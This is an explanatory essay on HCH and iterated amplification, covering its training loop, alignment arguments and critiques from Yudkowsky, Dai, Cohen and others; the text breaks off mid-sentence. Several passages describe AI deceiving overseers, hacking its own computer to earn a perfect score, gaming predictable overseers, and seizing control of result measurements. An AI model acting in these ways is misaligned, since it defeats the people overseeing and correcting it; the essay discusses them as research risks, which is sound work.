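# Training AI to imitate human answers: whether stacked human imitations (HCH) would be aligned, and how they could fail

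## How the scheme works: imitate a human, then let copies consult copies

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised question-answering system in which a person can consult perfect imitations of themselves, each of which can consult further imitations, and so on. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), named the idea in January 2016. Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it requires an unlimited number of perfect copies, but it describes the limit of a training method that a laboratory could use. The laboratory trains a model to answer as a human would, lets the human consult copies of that model, trains the next model on the resulting answers, and repeats. Christiano hoped that this would produce a system far more capable than any one person but still guided by the human's judgement.

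The method responds to a shortage of training signals. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that a machine-learning system improves at a task only if its developers can measure how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no single person can demonstrate good work on economic policy or the security of a large computer network, or reliably judge it, and the long-run results arrive too slowly to learn from. Developers then tend to use a measurable stand-in, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained hard enough on it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

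### Imitation, reward and approval

Imitation learning means training a model to predict, and so reproduce, what a demonstrator would do or say in a given situation. The most direct form is behavioural cloning, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates with a self-driving car. A person drives while the car records its sensor readings and the driver's actions, and a learning algorithm then fits a model that predicts the actions from the readings, regardless of the driver's goals. For a question-answering model, the demonstrations are questions paired with a person's answers. The model's training score improves as it gives more probability to the answer the person gave.

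Unlike imitation, reward modelling trains an agent to score well on a reward function that developers have fitted to user feedback (Leike et al., 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). Training for approval similarly teaches a model to produce whatever answer a human would rate highest. Suppose the task is to write an email declining an invitation. An imitation learner writes the email the demonstrator would have written, awkward phrases included. A model trained on ratings writes whichever email would be rated highest, which may be better than anything the demonstrator could write, or may exploit some weakness of the rater.

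Approval also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, distinguishes an agent that maximises a human's eventual evaluation from one whose plans the human evaluates before it acts. A plan to brainwash the human could score very well with the human after the brainwashing, but it scores badly with the human as they are now. Christiano gives related one-line definitions on the website Arbital, where an approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, and an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take. These actions can differ, because a chess player might strongly approve of a move that they would never have found.

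A perfect imitation of a person is only as capable as that person, although it can run faster and in many copies at once. HCH is an attempt to use that speed and those copies to exceed the person's ability.

### The definition, and how the recursion ends

Christiano's definition concerns a man called Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if Hugh had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. In symbols, let H(q, M) stand for the answer that the human gives to question q with machine M at hand. HCH is then a machine M for which

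M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

Christiano offered this as the best definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with ample time to think. He acknowledged that the definition had plenty of problems.

The definition is circular if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because every copy then does the same and no question gets answered. To avoid this, Hugh answers the questions he can, and for the others he passes down only questions smaller than the one he received, under some ordering in which questions can't keep getting smaller forever.

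Ought, a non-profit that studied this way of dividing work, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. One way to answer it takes three levels. At the top, Hugh splits the problem into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. He does the last himself and sends the other two to copies. The copy who receives 300 × 5019 doesn't see the original question. He asks another copy for 3 × 5019, planning to add two zeros to the answer. This third-level copy works out 15,057 without consulting anyone. The second-level copy turns that into 1,505,700, and another copy gets 250,950 for 50 × 5019 in the same way. Hugh adds these two figures to 5,019 and reports 1,761,669.

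Sub-questions can be smaller in ways other than having fewer digits. A mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture can ask copies to prove three lemmas that together imply it, and each copy can split its lemma further in the same way. A copy may also report that he made no progress, which is useful to the copy above him. As a safeguard for any real version, Ought gives each person a budget of calls. The person passes part of it down with each sub-question and gets back whatever the copies below did not use. HCH is the limiting case with no cap on the budget. If questions do not shrink as they are passed down, the equation above can have several solutions, some of them bad.

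### The training loop

Two operations turn the definition into a procedure. Amplification is the step in which the human answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of the current model. Distillation is the step in which developers train a new model to give directly the answers that the human and the copies produced together. Write Amplify(H, A) for the human H working with copies of model A. The loop is then:

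- Model A₀ imitates H alone.
- Model A₁ imitates Amplify(H, A₀), the human consulting copies of A₀.
- Model Aₙ₊₁ imitates Amplify(H, Aₙ), and so on.

H is the same human, or pool of humans, throughout, and only the assistants change. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this version imitative amplification to distinguish it from approval-based amplification. In the approval-based version, the new model learns to produce whatever answer the amplified human would rate highest.

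Christiano and colleagues ran the loop continuously rather than in separate generations. Their procedure draws a question, and H asks a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time, with the current model answering each. H then gives a final answer, and the system stores the whole transcript. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns from these transcripts to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the results, and this stand-in generates most of the training data. The main model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers. At the start, the main model answers at random, so it can't help H. It first learns the easy answers that H can give unaided. H can then use those answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these too, so the range of questions it can handle gradually grows.

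The nearest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a compute-intensive search through possible continuations uses those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. The search corresponds to amplification and the retraining to distillation. But the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no such outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human picks sub-questions and combines the replies.

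Christiano and colleagues tested whether training stays stable without an outside score. They chose five artificial tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and repeatedly applying a shuffle of 64 items. A hand-written program replaced the human and split each problem up. The models learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. This is decent evidence that the loop can run, but because a program did the splitting, the experiment didn't test whether people can split up real work.

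### Why HCH is the fixed point

Each round of the loop replaces the current model with an imitation of the human consulting that model. The model reaches a fixed point, where another round leaves it unchanged, when it already answers as the human consulting it would. That condition, M(q) = H(q, M), is the definition of HCH. Hubinger shows formally in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that if the training questions come from a distribution that covers every possible question, the model with the best achievable score satisfies this equation.

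In the multiplication problem, if imitation is perfect at each round, A₀ can do 3 × 5019, because Hugh can do it unaided. A₁ can do 300 × 5019, and A₂ can do 351 × 5019. A₃ and every later model give the same answer to 351 × 5019 as A₂. Answers to harder questions take more rounds to stop changing. If every answer eventually stops changing, the sequence approaches HCH. According to Hubinger, reaching that limit exactly would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

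A real model therefore falls short of HCH. If P is an actual prediction algorithm, Christiano writes HCHᴾ for P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The human in that definition adjusts to P's imperfect output, as a sensible person with unreliable assistants would, by asking for less and checking more. "P's prediction of HCH" instead means P's best guess at what the ideal tree of flawless copies would answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to be the worse predictor of the two, but it can be trained, because a laboratory can give a person today's model, ask them a question and record the answer. No laboratory can record an answer from ideal HCH. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* makes this point about a related variant, a system trained to please ideal HCH. Nobody can supply the scores that HCH would give, so the system can't be trained conventionally.

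According to Christiano and colleagues, developers use the tree to generate training data, one layer at a time, and then discard it. The finished model need not work like a group of Hugh's copies consulting one another. It may reach the same answers in a quite different way, including by rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole. It also means that we can't infer how the model works internally from the structure of HCH.

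Christiano's plan also involves more than imitation. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, Alex Zhu (2018) says people often mistakenly think the agenda consists only of imitating, amplifying and imitating again. On Zhu's account, imitation mainly gives each new model a starting point, and most of the safety comes from further training in which the amplified system rewards and inspects the new model.

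The copies in HCH are models that learn to imitate a person from that person's answers alone, not uploads. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, made by scanning it. It would reproduce the person's answers by reproducing the brain processes that generate them, which is why some critics would rather wait for uploads.

### The plain tree and strong HCH

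In the plain version, which researchers often call weak HCH, a copy receives a question in ordinary text, may ask sub-questions, returns an answer, and then stops existing. Every message has to be short enough for one person to read and write in the time allowed. This rules out some very simple jobs, such as sorting a list of a million names, because no copy would have time to read the whole question.

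Strong HCH lifts the limit with pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data, and a copy who receives one can open it or pass it on unopened. For example, a copy given a pointer to the million names can look at the first few and pass on a pointer to the rest. Pointers can also stand for other copies. In Ought's account, a person who sends a message to the copy labelled @1 gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for that copy after the exchange. The person can ask @2 a follow-up question, which it will answer with the earlier conversation available, or return to @1 and try a different question. The copies now keep state, meaning that earlier events affect what they do later.

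Zhu's description goes further and lets the copies talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. Ought prefers to keep stored data unchangeable. If a copy can affect the rest of the tree only through its reply, its job is simply to give the most helpful reply to whoever asked. Its job is harder to describe if it can also change records that distant copies rely on. The term "HCH" can also be confusing, because by 2018 Christiano used it for the strong version while most other people used it for the plain tree.

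### Ten levels, ten queries, one day

An infinite tree gives the imagination little to hold on to. A reader of Christiano's post asked for the hardest problem that a limited one could solve, with ten levels, ten queries for each person and one day of thinking time apiece. One person sits at the top, ten at the second level, a hundred at the third, and 10⁹ at the tenth. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

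or about 3 million person-years, with nobody working longer than a day. Zhu's picture of what a useful AI assistant might stand in for is a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years. The tree contains roughly 300 times as much labour. Under perfect imitation it corresponds to model A₉ in the training loop.

Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies can pass pointers, though he added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. The reader correctly replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. If the tree did reach general relativity, then, no one in it would have had time to learn the subject. The knowledge would have to be in the written record, and Zhu compares the people to ants in a colony, each carrying out a small part of a process that none of them understands.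 Whether serious thinking still works when it is divided up this way is an open empirical question.

The one-day limit also depends on not counting the time each person spends waiting for the copies below. This is harmless with imitations but not with real people in an experiment, who keep thinking while they wait. Ought's preferred fix is to give the task, after each sub-question, to a new worker who has only the notes.

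### What "aligned" means

People who argue over whether HCH would be aligned use the word in at least three senses.

The narrowest definition of alignment concerns intent. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys apples because they believe the operator likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the operator prefers oranges. The definition covers motives, but not knowledge or skill. Christiano says an aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by mistake.

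Others call a system aligned if it has good values, meaning that it cares about the right things whether or not anyone asked it to. A devoted and capable assistant to a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant in Christiano's sense but fails this test. Still others call a system aligned if people would be glad to have run it. This depends on results, and therefore also on competence, luck and the wisdom of whoever gave the instructions. A well-meaning system with decent values can fail this test by making one honest but serious mistake.

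Which objections matter depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that HCH would be good to have run, then it is a serious objection that most people, given enormous power, would do terrible damage by accident. That objection hardly affects the more modest claim that a helpful person's copies would be trying to help. Zhu's summary uses "aligned" in this modest sense. The agenda's goal is to build assistants that try to help their operators and never attempt to kill or manipulate them, and it explicitly does not guarantee preventing nuclear war or dictatorship.

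### Using the system as an overseer

People want such a system mostly to supervise other AI. Suppose a coding agent submits a fifty-thousand-line change to a bank's software. One reviewer cannot read it all, but a reviewer with copies can ask one copy whether the change matches its description and another whether any of it sends data outside the bank. Those copies can divide the questions further, file by file. The reviewer's verdict can block the change or serve as the reward for training the coding agent.

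In Hubinger's proposal, the human and the current copies also supervise the training of their successor. Whenever the target of its training changes, they examine the new model for deception or other dangerous behaviour, using tools that expose its internal workings and inputs designed to provoke it. Full examinations take a lot of work, so Zhu describes random audits with heavy penalties, like those of a tax authority. The overseer is supposed to keep its lead because amplification adds more capability than distillation loses, so each new model is stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the human working with a whole team of predecessors. Hubinger doubts that this lead is guaranteed. A model can outdo the team it imitates if it compresses the team's work into something more efficient, and it has to do some of that for its training to be practical at all. Even an overseer that is stronger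 overall could miss a deception if hiding one is easier than finding it.

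## The case for building on imitated humans

Supporters of the scheme argue that an exact copy of a person's behaviour has that person's properties and no others. If a programmer would never hide a malicious instruction in a bank's software, an exact imitation of that programmer would never do so either. Ordinary training does not provide this assurance, because it selects a model for passing a test, whatever else the model does.

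### X and only X

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a critic of Christiano's scheme, calls this difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) illustrates it with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can test the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and score its success rate and number of moves. But a program could get a perfect score while also switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals, and the cube tests would never reveal this. The developers could add a test for radio signals only if they had thought of that possibility, and the list of other possible side effects is endless.

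Here X is "solves the cube", which is easy to test. The developers want a program optimised for X and nothing else, and no simple score measures that. A careful team therefore has more problems to solve than a careless one, which can stop after training on the score for X. Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful team's project.

With imitation, the developers ask instead for the program that a particular programmer would write. If that programmer would write a plain cube solver, a program that also sends phone signals is a bad imitation. Yudkowsky grants that exact imitation would avoid the problem completely, because the outputs would have "only and exactly whatever properties the human already has". He also accepts that some people would be safe to copy. He calls Christiano "reasonably aligned" and would be fairly comfortable giving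 him the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back. But he doubts that safety would survive much inexactness in the imitation.

Supporters extend the argument from a single copy to the whole training loop by induction. Model A₀ imitates the human H, so it is as well-intentioned as H. When H consults copies of A₀, H or an imitation of H makes every decision, so the group should be well-intentioned too. Model A₁ imitates the group, so it has the same good intentions if training adds no behaviour of its own. Each further round adds capability without changing the intentions. The approach also has a practical advantage, because a laboratory can record many thousands of people working for ten minutes but cannot record anyone working for ten thousand years.

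### Who does the optimising

Optimising means searching through many possibilities for one that scores well, and a blind search could turn up the cube solver with the phone signals. Hubinger argues that developers should be able to ensure that all the optimising in HCH comes from people, because HCH consists entirely of people, whom developers can choose and tell how to work. Among other things, developers would have to prevent memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because copies find them catchy or persuasive, whether or not they are true. Hubinger accepts that much depends on who the people are, and that they could carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

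No laboratory will ever reach HCH, but Hubinger argues that what it would be like still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for it. He calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. Training harder on such an objective moves the model towards something known to be acceptable. For imitative amplification, the endpoint is HCH, a tree of people, which we can at least reason about.

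One objection is that a model could break into the computer it runs on, then print exactly the answers HCH would give and earn a perfect score. Hubinger replies by counting every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output. That fixes the definition, but a laboratory that compares only text will still miss the break-in.

Hubinger would also instruct the people in the tree not to carry out arbitrary programs step by step. People can follow rules they don't understand, so a tree of well-meaning people could run a harmful AI by hand. Critics replied that strict enough instructions can make any tree safe. A tree whose members may answer only simple arithmetic questions is harmless but useless, so the claim that HCH is aligned means little until someone says how capable the tree has to be. Hubinger accepted the point, and he thinks a tree of carefully instructed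 people is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI than to be misaligned. This concession weakens his case, because a laboratory that is losing to its rivals will be tempted to relax the instructions.

### Does approval-based amplification differ?

Approval-based amplification has a different limit from HCH. Hubinger describes it as a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model searches for the answer that the people and models below it would rate highest. People are already easy to flatter and mislead, and each layer of models adds another chance for an answer to be rated highest because it fools the judge.

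William Saunders argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) that imitation can lead to the same answers as training on approval. A person in the tree could generate candidate answers, ask the copies to rate each one, and report the candidate with the highest rating. A model that imitates this person learns to give highly rated answers. A model trained on approval proposes an answer itself, and training then makes that answer more likely in proportion to its rating. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, Saunders wrote, both models end up giving the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest. If some answer would trick the overseer, both models will find it.

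Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that both of these procedures sounded like reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He said a true imitation learner would train on the answers that the human and the copies actually gave. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these schemes, made a similar point: if the amplified human searches only briefly for safety, the model should reproduce that brief search and never reach the top-rated answer. Saunders answered that he meant imitation of a person who is free to search as much as they like. Instructions could forbid long searches, but this might also make the system less capable, and someone would have to work out what a safe limited search looks like. Hubinger agrees with Shah and Dai.

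The more candidate answers someone compares, the more likely they are to find one that tricks the judge. Suppose one candidate in a million would trick the judge into giving it top marks. Someone who compares ten candidates has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a trick answer, while someone who compares a million has about a 63% chance. Dai suggested quantilisation, which means picking at random from the best-rated candidates instead of always taking the top one. Picking from the top 1% would give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting a trick answer.

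So the two methods differ only while the people in the tree keep their searches short. Saunders later said much the same. He would use imitation wherever a problem can be solved without search, and fall back on approval where it can't. He worried that many problems need search, including finding better ways to split up questions than the ones people already know.

Christiano leans towards approval, and says in a reply to Shah in the comments on Saunders's post that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. He argues that copying an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's job, and that a model will never have the capacity to copy a whole team of its predecessors exactly. A rough copy may also fail at the task. For example, a robot that approximately reproduces the movements for picking up a glass may well fail to pick it up.

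### What Christiano relies on instead

In replies printed within *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he doesn't find perfect imitation plausible and says his approach doesn't depend on it. He also doesn't endorse the general principle that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned.

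Christiano's first argument relies on the absence of harmful optimisation. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because of some optimisation pressure within it. He plans to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any, and repeat. For example, copies who each check one line of a proof make the group more reliable, and nothing in their work selects for deception. By contrast, copies who search a billion arguments for the most convincing one are selecting for persuasiveness, and they may pick something false. Christiano admits that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that if they do, "we're back to square one".

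He also relies on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer judges a weaker agent's actions with some access to how the agent chose them. One way to provide that access is for the agent to share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with a second model that explains the agent's actions. In the Rubik's Cube case, the overseer could ask why the program keeps writing to memory when it has nothing to store. The second model would draw on the same knowledge that produced the program, so it would be more likely to give the real reason than an outsider reading the code.

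Overseeing individual actions can miss a model that behaves badly only in rare situations. To address this, Christiano looks to methods for improving a model's worst-case behaviour. Researchers might search for situations in which the model is especially likely to cause harm. For example, they might take a coding agent that behaves well on ordinary requests and give it thousands of strange ones designed to tempt it into sabotage. They might also prove that the model won't cause harm, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

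Christiano calls informed oversight and worst-case reliability hard problems, and even if they were solved, the approach would still depend on the assumption that amplification works. In 2018 he saw no reason to be very pessimistic about either. Part of his case is that rival approaches to alignment run into most of the same difficulties. He concedes that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but this doesn't trouble him much because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face.

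### Cheap and honest

A commenter who writes as Vaniver reads the scheme differently. On this reading, the base unit only has to be cheap to run and honest. It doesn't have to be good, whereas Christiano's expectation about people makes the base human's character seem important. A unit is honest in this sense if it puts all of its computation into answering its question and if units exchange messages only in plain English that an operator can read. An honest unit asked for two times two answers "four" because that is correct, without considering what the questioner will do next.

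Alignment researchers also call this property myopia. Hubinger describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say. A non-myopic model chooses its output by the consequences. In this training loop, the model has to predict a human who reads its answers, so a non-myopic model could give simpler and less useful answers to make that human easier to predict.

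Vaniver compares a system of honest units to a bureaucracy in which everyone does their job. An inspector can learn what is going on from the official paperwork, because nobody sets up a second, secret bureaucracy unless told to. But real officials also learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear, and Vaniver warns that training doesn't produce honest units by default. This reading therefore depends less on the base human's values but just as much on the training.

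It fits Christiano's own definition of alignment, which covers only motives. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano says humanity might gradually settle on values it would once have rejected, and he treats this as a separate danger. By then people would be content with those values, and nobody outside the process could tell them to start again. Honest copies could faithfully carry out a foolish plan, so for HCH to produce good outcomes, the base human still needs good values and good judgement.

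### Cohen's households

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to use imitations without arranging them in a tree. A system would imitate whole groups of people, and operators would run very many of these imitations at much faster than human speed. Each group would live in a house with a computer and take turns at the keyboard. The computer would show them images, video and audio, and the system would learn to predict what they type in response. Each household would have a number, which operators could put in front of the input to choose which household to imitate. Cohen wanted households of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

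In the simplest version, the operators stop training once the imitation is good enough and then run copies of it. Cohen also described a version that keeps learning. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the humans do. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold ε, the real humans choose the action. Otherwise the system imitates them.

This rule limits how far the imitation can stray. The system combines many hypotheses about the humans into one prediction, weighting each by its current probability. Its expected gain works out as the weighted average distance between the individual hypotheses and the combined prediction. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another.) No distance is negative, so no single hypothesis can contribute more than the total. If the true hypothesis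 has probability w, then whenever the system acts on its own,

w × (distance from the truth to the prediction) < ε,

and the distance is less than ε/w. With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the distance is below 0.01. It follows that the system gives a probability of less than 1% to anything the humans would never do. One per cent is far too much for a system that takes millions of actions, so a real threshold would have to be much lower. The guarantee also fails if the true hypothesis isn't among those the system considers.

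Cohen preferred this arrangement to HCH because capable copies could organize themselves like a company, deciding how many others to put on a task and changing how they report to one another, whereas HCH has a fixed tree structure. Cohen also worried that the real human in HCH might end up acting only as the manager. The model would then get no further training on the ordinary work below, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. Developers can avoid this by also training on the human's answers to smaller tasks.

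The HCH tree has the advantage of keeping each job short. A copy answers one question and stops, so a recording of a person answering one question is a fair guide to what it should do. An imitation that works for years at high speed will meet situations that no recording covers. The real humans who step in can't keep up either, because an imitation running at 100 times human speed gets through nearly three years of experience in ten days. Cohen's answer was that the humans could review perhaps the last hundred actions and rely on good notes for the rest. But then the system is imitating someone with amnesia who works from notes, which brings it much closer to the short-lived workers in the tree.

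Cohen hoped that enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, through worldwide coordination and policing. He was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough, about one for each person to be monitored, and thought he might be persuaded that a thousand would be. He also argued that the copies wouldn't threaten human survival even if their values were slightly off. Dai doubted that they could take on this policing role without starting a war. Dai also thought that a dangerous AI might arrive first, because it could skip the work of modelling human values accurately. Even so, Dai thought the idea might belong in a portfolio of approaches.

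### Christiano and Hubinger since 2023

Christiano has become more guarded about how far iterated amplification can go. In 2023, after OpenAI announced a team to align superhuman AI, he wrote that the method was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. Much of the obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which are so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw even when everyone suspects one. But he saw little sign that they would be a practical problem for AI only modestly better than people, and he described splitting up tasks as a core part of the default approach at all the leading laboratories.

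He also distinguished the case for iterated amplification, which depends on HCH being good, from OpenAI's plan at the time. As he understood it, that plan relied on teams of weaker AI systems being able to catch a stronger one misbehaving. Christiano still preferred to have overseers judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out. However, an AI may know things about the consequences that its overseers don't, so they may reject good ideas. Judging actions by their results avoids this problem, but it rewards an AI for seizing control of whatever measures the results.

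Hubinger moved from training models to imitate people to using their predictions more broadly. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world and propose choosing its context so that the text it predicts is useful. For instance, a user might supply the opening of a paper by a careful alignment researcher and let the model predict the rest. In *Interactions with other approaches*, they call imitation learning very closely related to their own method. The broader method can draw on more than a fixed pool of demonstrators, but they say it has potentially fatal safety problems, including that the model may predict what a dangerous AI would have written.

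By late 2025, Hubinger thought training models purely to predict was less likely to cause catastrophe, and he lowered his estimate of the chance from 5–10% to 1–5%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he writes that such models have remained predictors through substantial scaling and have not become agents with aims of their own. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward an AI for gathering resources and power. This is encouraging for imitation learning as a starting point, but it is much weaker evidence about AI systems that developers go on to train by reward.

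Hubinger still wants ways for people to oversee AI smarter than themselves, and he thinks models may now be capable enough to start putting some of the ideas into practice. Results so far are limited. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog, reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after research during much of 2025. Its tentative explanation is that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, which makes them a poor test of methods meant to help people reason.

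## The case that humans are unsafe to copy and scale up

The inductive argument for HCH starts from a human who would be safe to copy. Critics reply that few people, perhaps none, meet that condition. They argue that people behave reasonably well in ordinary conditions, but that a system far more capable than any person would face very different ones, where even someone without malice could go wrong. A perfect copy of that person would go wrong in the same way.

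### "A human" or "you specifically"

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, thought that people are unaligned with themselves as well as with each other. He said so there in a discussion of an experiment in which programmers worked on problems in ten-minute relays. Most people, he said, would probably destroy themselves by accident if they had massive power over the universe, and might take humanity with them. He thought he might avoid this, but only because he keeps the risk in mind. He doubted that he would have been safe to scale up five years earlier, even by his own values.

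A participant then asked whether HCH imitates "a human" or "you specifically". Copies of you would at least start with your values, though they might not be good for anyone else. But if the model imitates "a human", the participant said, the problem that humans are "unfriendly by default" returns. ("Friendly" is an older term for an AI that is good for humanity.) Someone answered that enough training data could only come from many people, so the model would have to imitate a generic human, a blend of many individuals.

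Developers can imitate one particular person by taking a model that already predicts human writing in general and training it further on that person's answers. This takes far less data than training a model from scratch, though the model keeps some of what it learned from millions of other writers. Developers can therefore choose to imitate one person or a pool of people, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

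### Values formed in ordinary conditions

Wei Dai has made the fullest case that people are unsafe to scale up, in a series of posts from 2018 on, collected on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Dai starts from a familiar weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may fail on pictures unlike those it learned from, or on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to be more reliable outside that range.

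Dai used to think human failings were like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested a worse possibility, that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on this idea, quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

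An AI that is trying to help people could still push them out of that region. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could offer them pleasures that are irresistible to some part of their motivation, as video games now are to some people. Even finding out what someone likes most is risky, because a thorough search for the most appealing option is also a search for weak points in that person's values. And if people ask for moral arguments, the AI may produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

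Dai treats deliberate manipulation as a separate problem. In a world with many AI systems, their owners have a reason to use them to change other people's values. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job, because it is simple to measure whether the target has come to accept the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but also the conversations through which people improve their views. People with simple, fixed values can tell their AI to block anything that might change their minds, but that defense doesn't work for people who are unsure of their values and want to keep learning.

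One commenter objected that gut feelings protect us, for example by making us reject a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied with a case in which our gut feelings have no relevant experience to draw on. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. You would have to decide whether you may switch it off, whether it matters if you save the game first but never intend to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in another copy on the same computer. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

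Rohin Shah thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and notice that a situation is strange. Human reasoning has also worked well far outside the conditions in which it evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool classifiers lie very close to their training data. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both can be wrong in the same direction, or one can override the other. He offered Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such weaknesses in others, and expected a powerful AI to do it better.

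Shah's point weakens the analogy but doesn't remove the worry. People have reasoned their way through new conditions over generations, with time to argue and recover from mistakes, whereas HCH might have to settle comparable questions in a few days. How often human judgement fails under such pressure is an empirical question, and Dai has asked for research on how large the problem is.

### What people want from morality

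In 2021 Dai added a worry about people's motives for moral reflection. Many alignment researchers picture someone who suspects their moral views are confused and is eager to correct them. Dai thinks this describes moral philosophers, and the researchers themselves, better than it describes most people. Dai quotes Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which argues that people largely use displays of morality to gain standing in their group. Storr cites, for example, a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of which were anonymous. He also quotes statements by Gandhi about black Africans and by the birth-control campaigner Marie Stopes about eugenics that would appal most of their admirers today.

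This matters for HCH because its supporters often expect a person with enough time and help to reach better views. But if someone asks a helpful AI to make them more moral, and partly means having fewer doubts about what they already believe, the AI will make their errors permanent by doing as they ask.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that status shapes the morality nearly everyone professes, including philosophers, whose group rewards different behaviour. In Kosoy's view, people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and competition for status determines only which values they claim to have. If Kosoy is right, reflection is less likely to corrupt people's values. But HCH learns from what people say and do, so it would copy the professed values along with the real ones.

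### When the data come from many people

Pooling many people's judgments clearly helps when their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that some models trained to predict the moves in human chess games played better than any of the players they had learned from. They did so only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable answers. Favouring the most probable move works like a majority vote among the players, which cancels out blunders that only a few of them would make.

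But a vote can't fix a mistake that most of the pool shares, and people may disagree without either side being mistaken. Robotics researchers have found such disagreements even in simple tasks. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) describes teaching a robot arm to put a nut on a peg. One person moves the arm across the table and then down, and another moves it down and then across. If developers add a few of the second person's demonstrations to the training data of a model that learned from the first, the retrained model is fitted to both. An average of the two movements would be a diagonal that neither person used. The proposed remedy is to measure how well each new demonstration fits the existing model, and to guide people towards compatible ones while they are recording. This is reasonable for placing a nut on a peg, but with moral questions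 it would mean coaching dissenters to agree with whoever answered first.

### Ten linked decisions

The problem is more serious when a series of decisions should follow one principle. A hospital might ask for rulings on ten donated kidneys. In the pool of base humans, 60% would give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life, and 40% would give it to the patient who has waited longest. The two principles favour different patients in all ten cases. Any one person would apply the same principle to all ten.

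Now suppose that the model answers each case by a fresh draw from the pool. The chance that all ten rulings follow the same principle is
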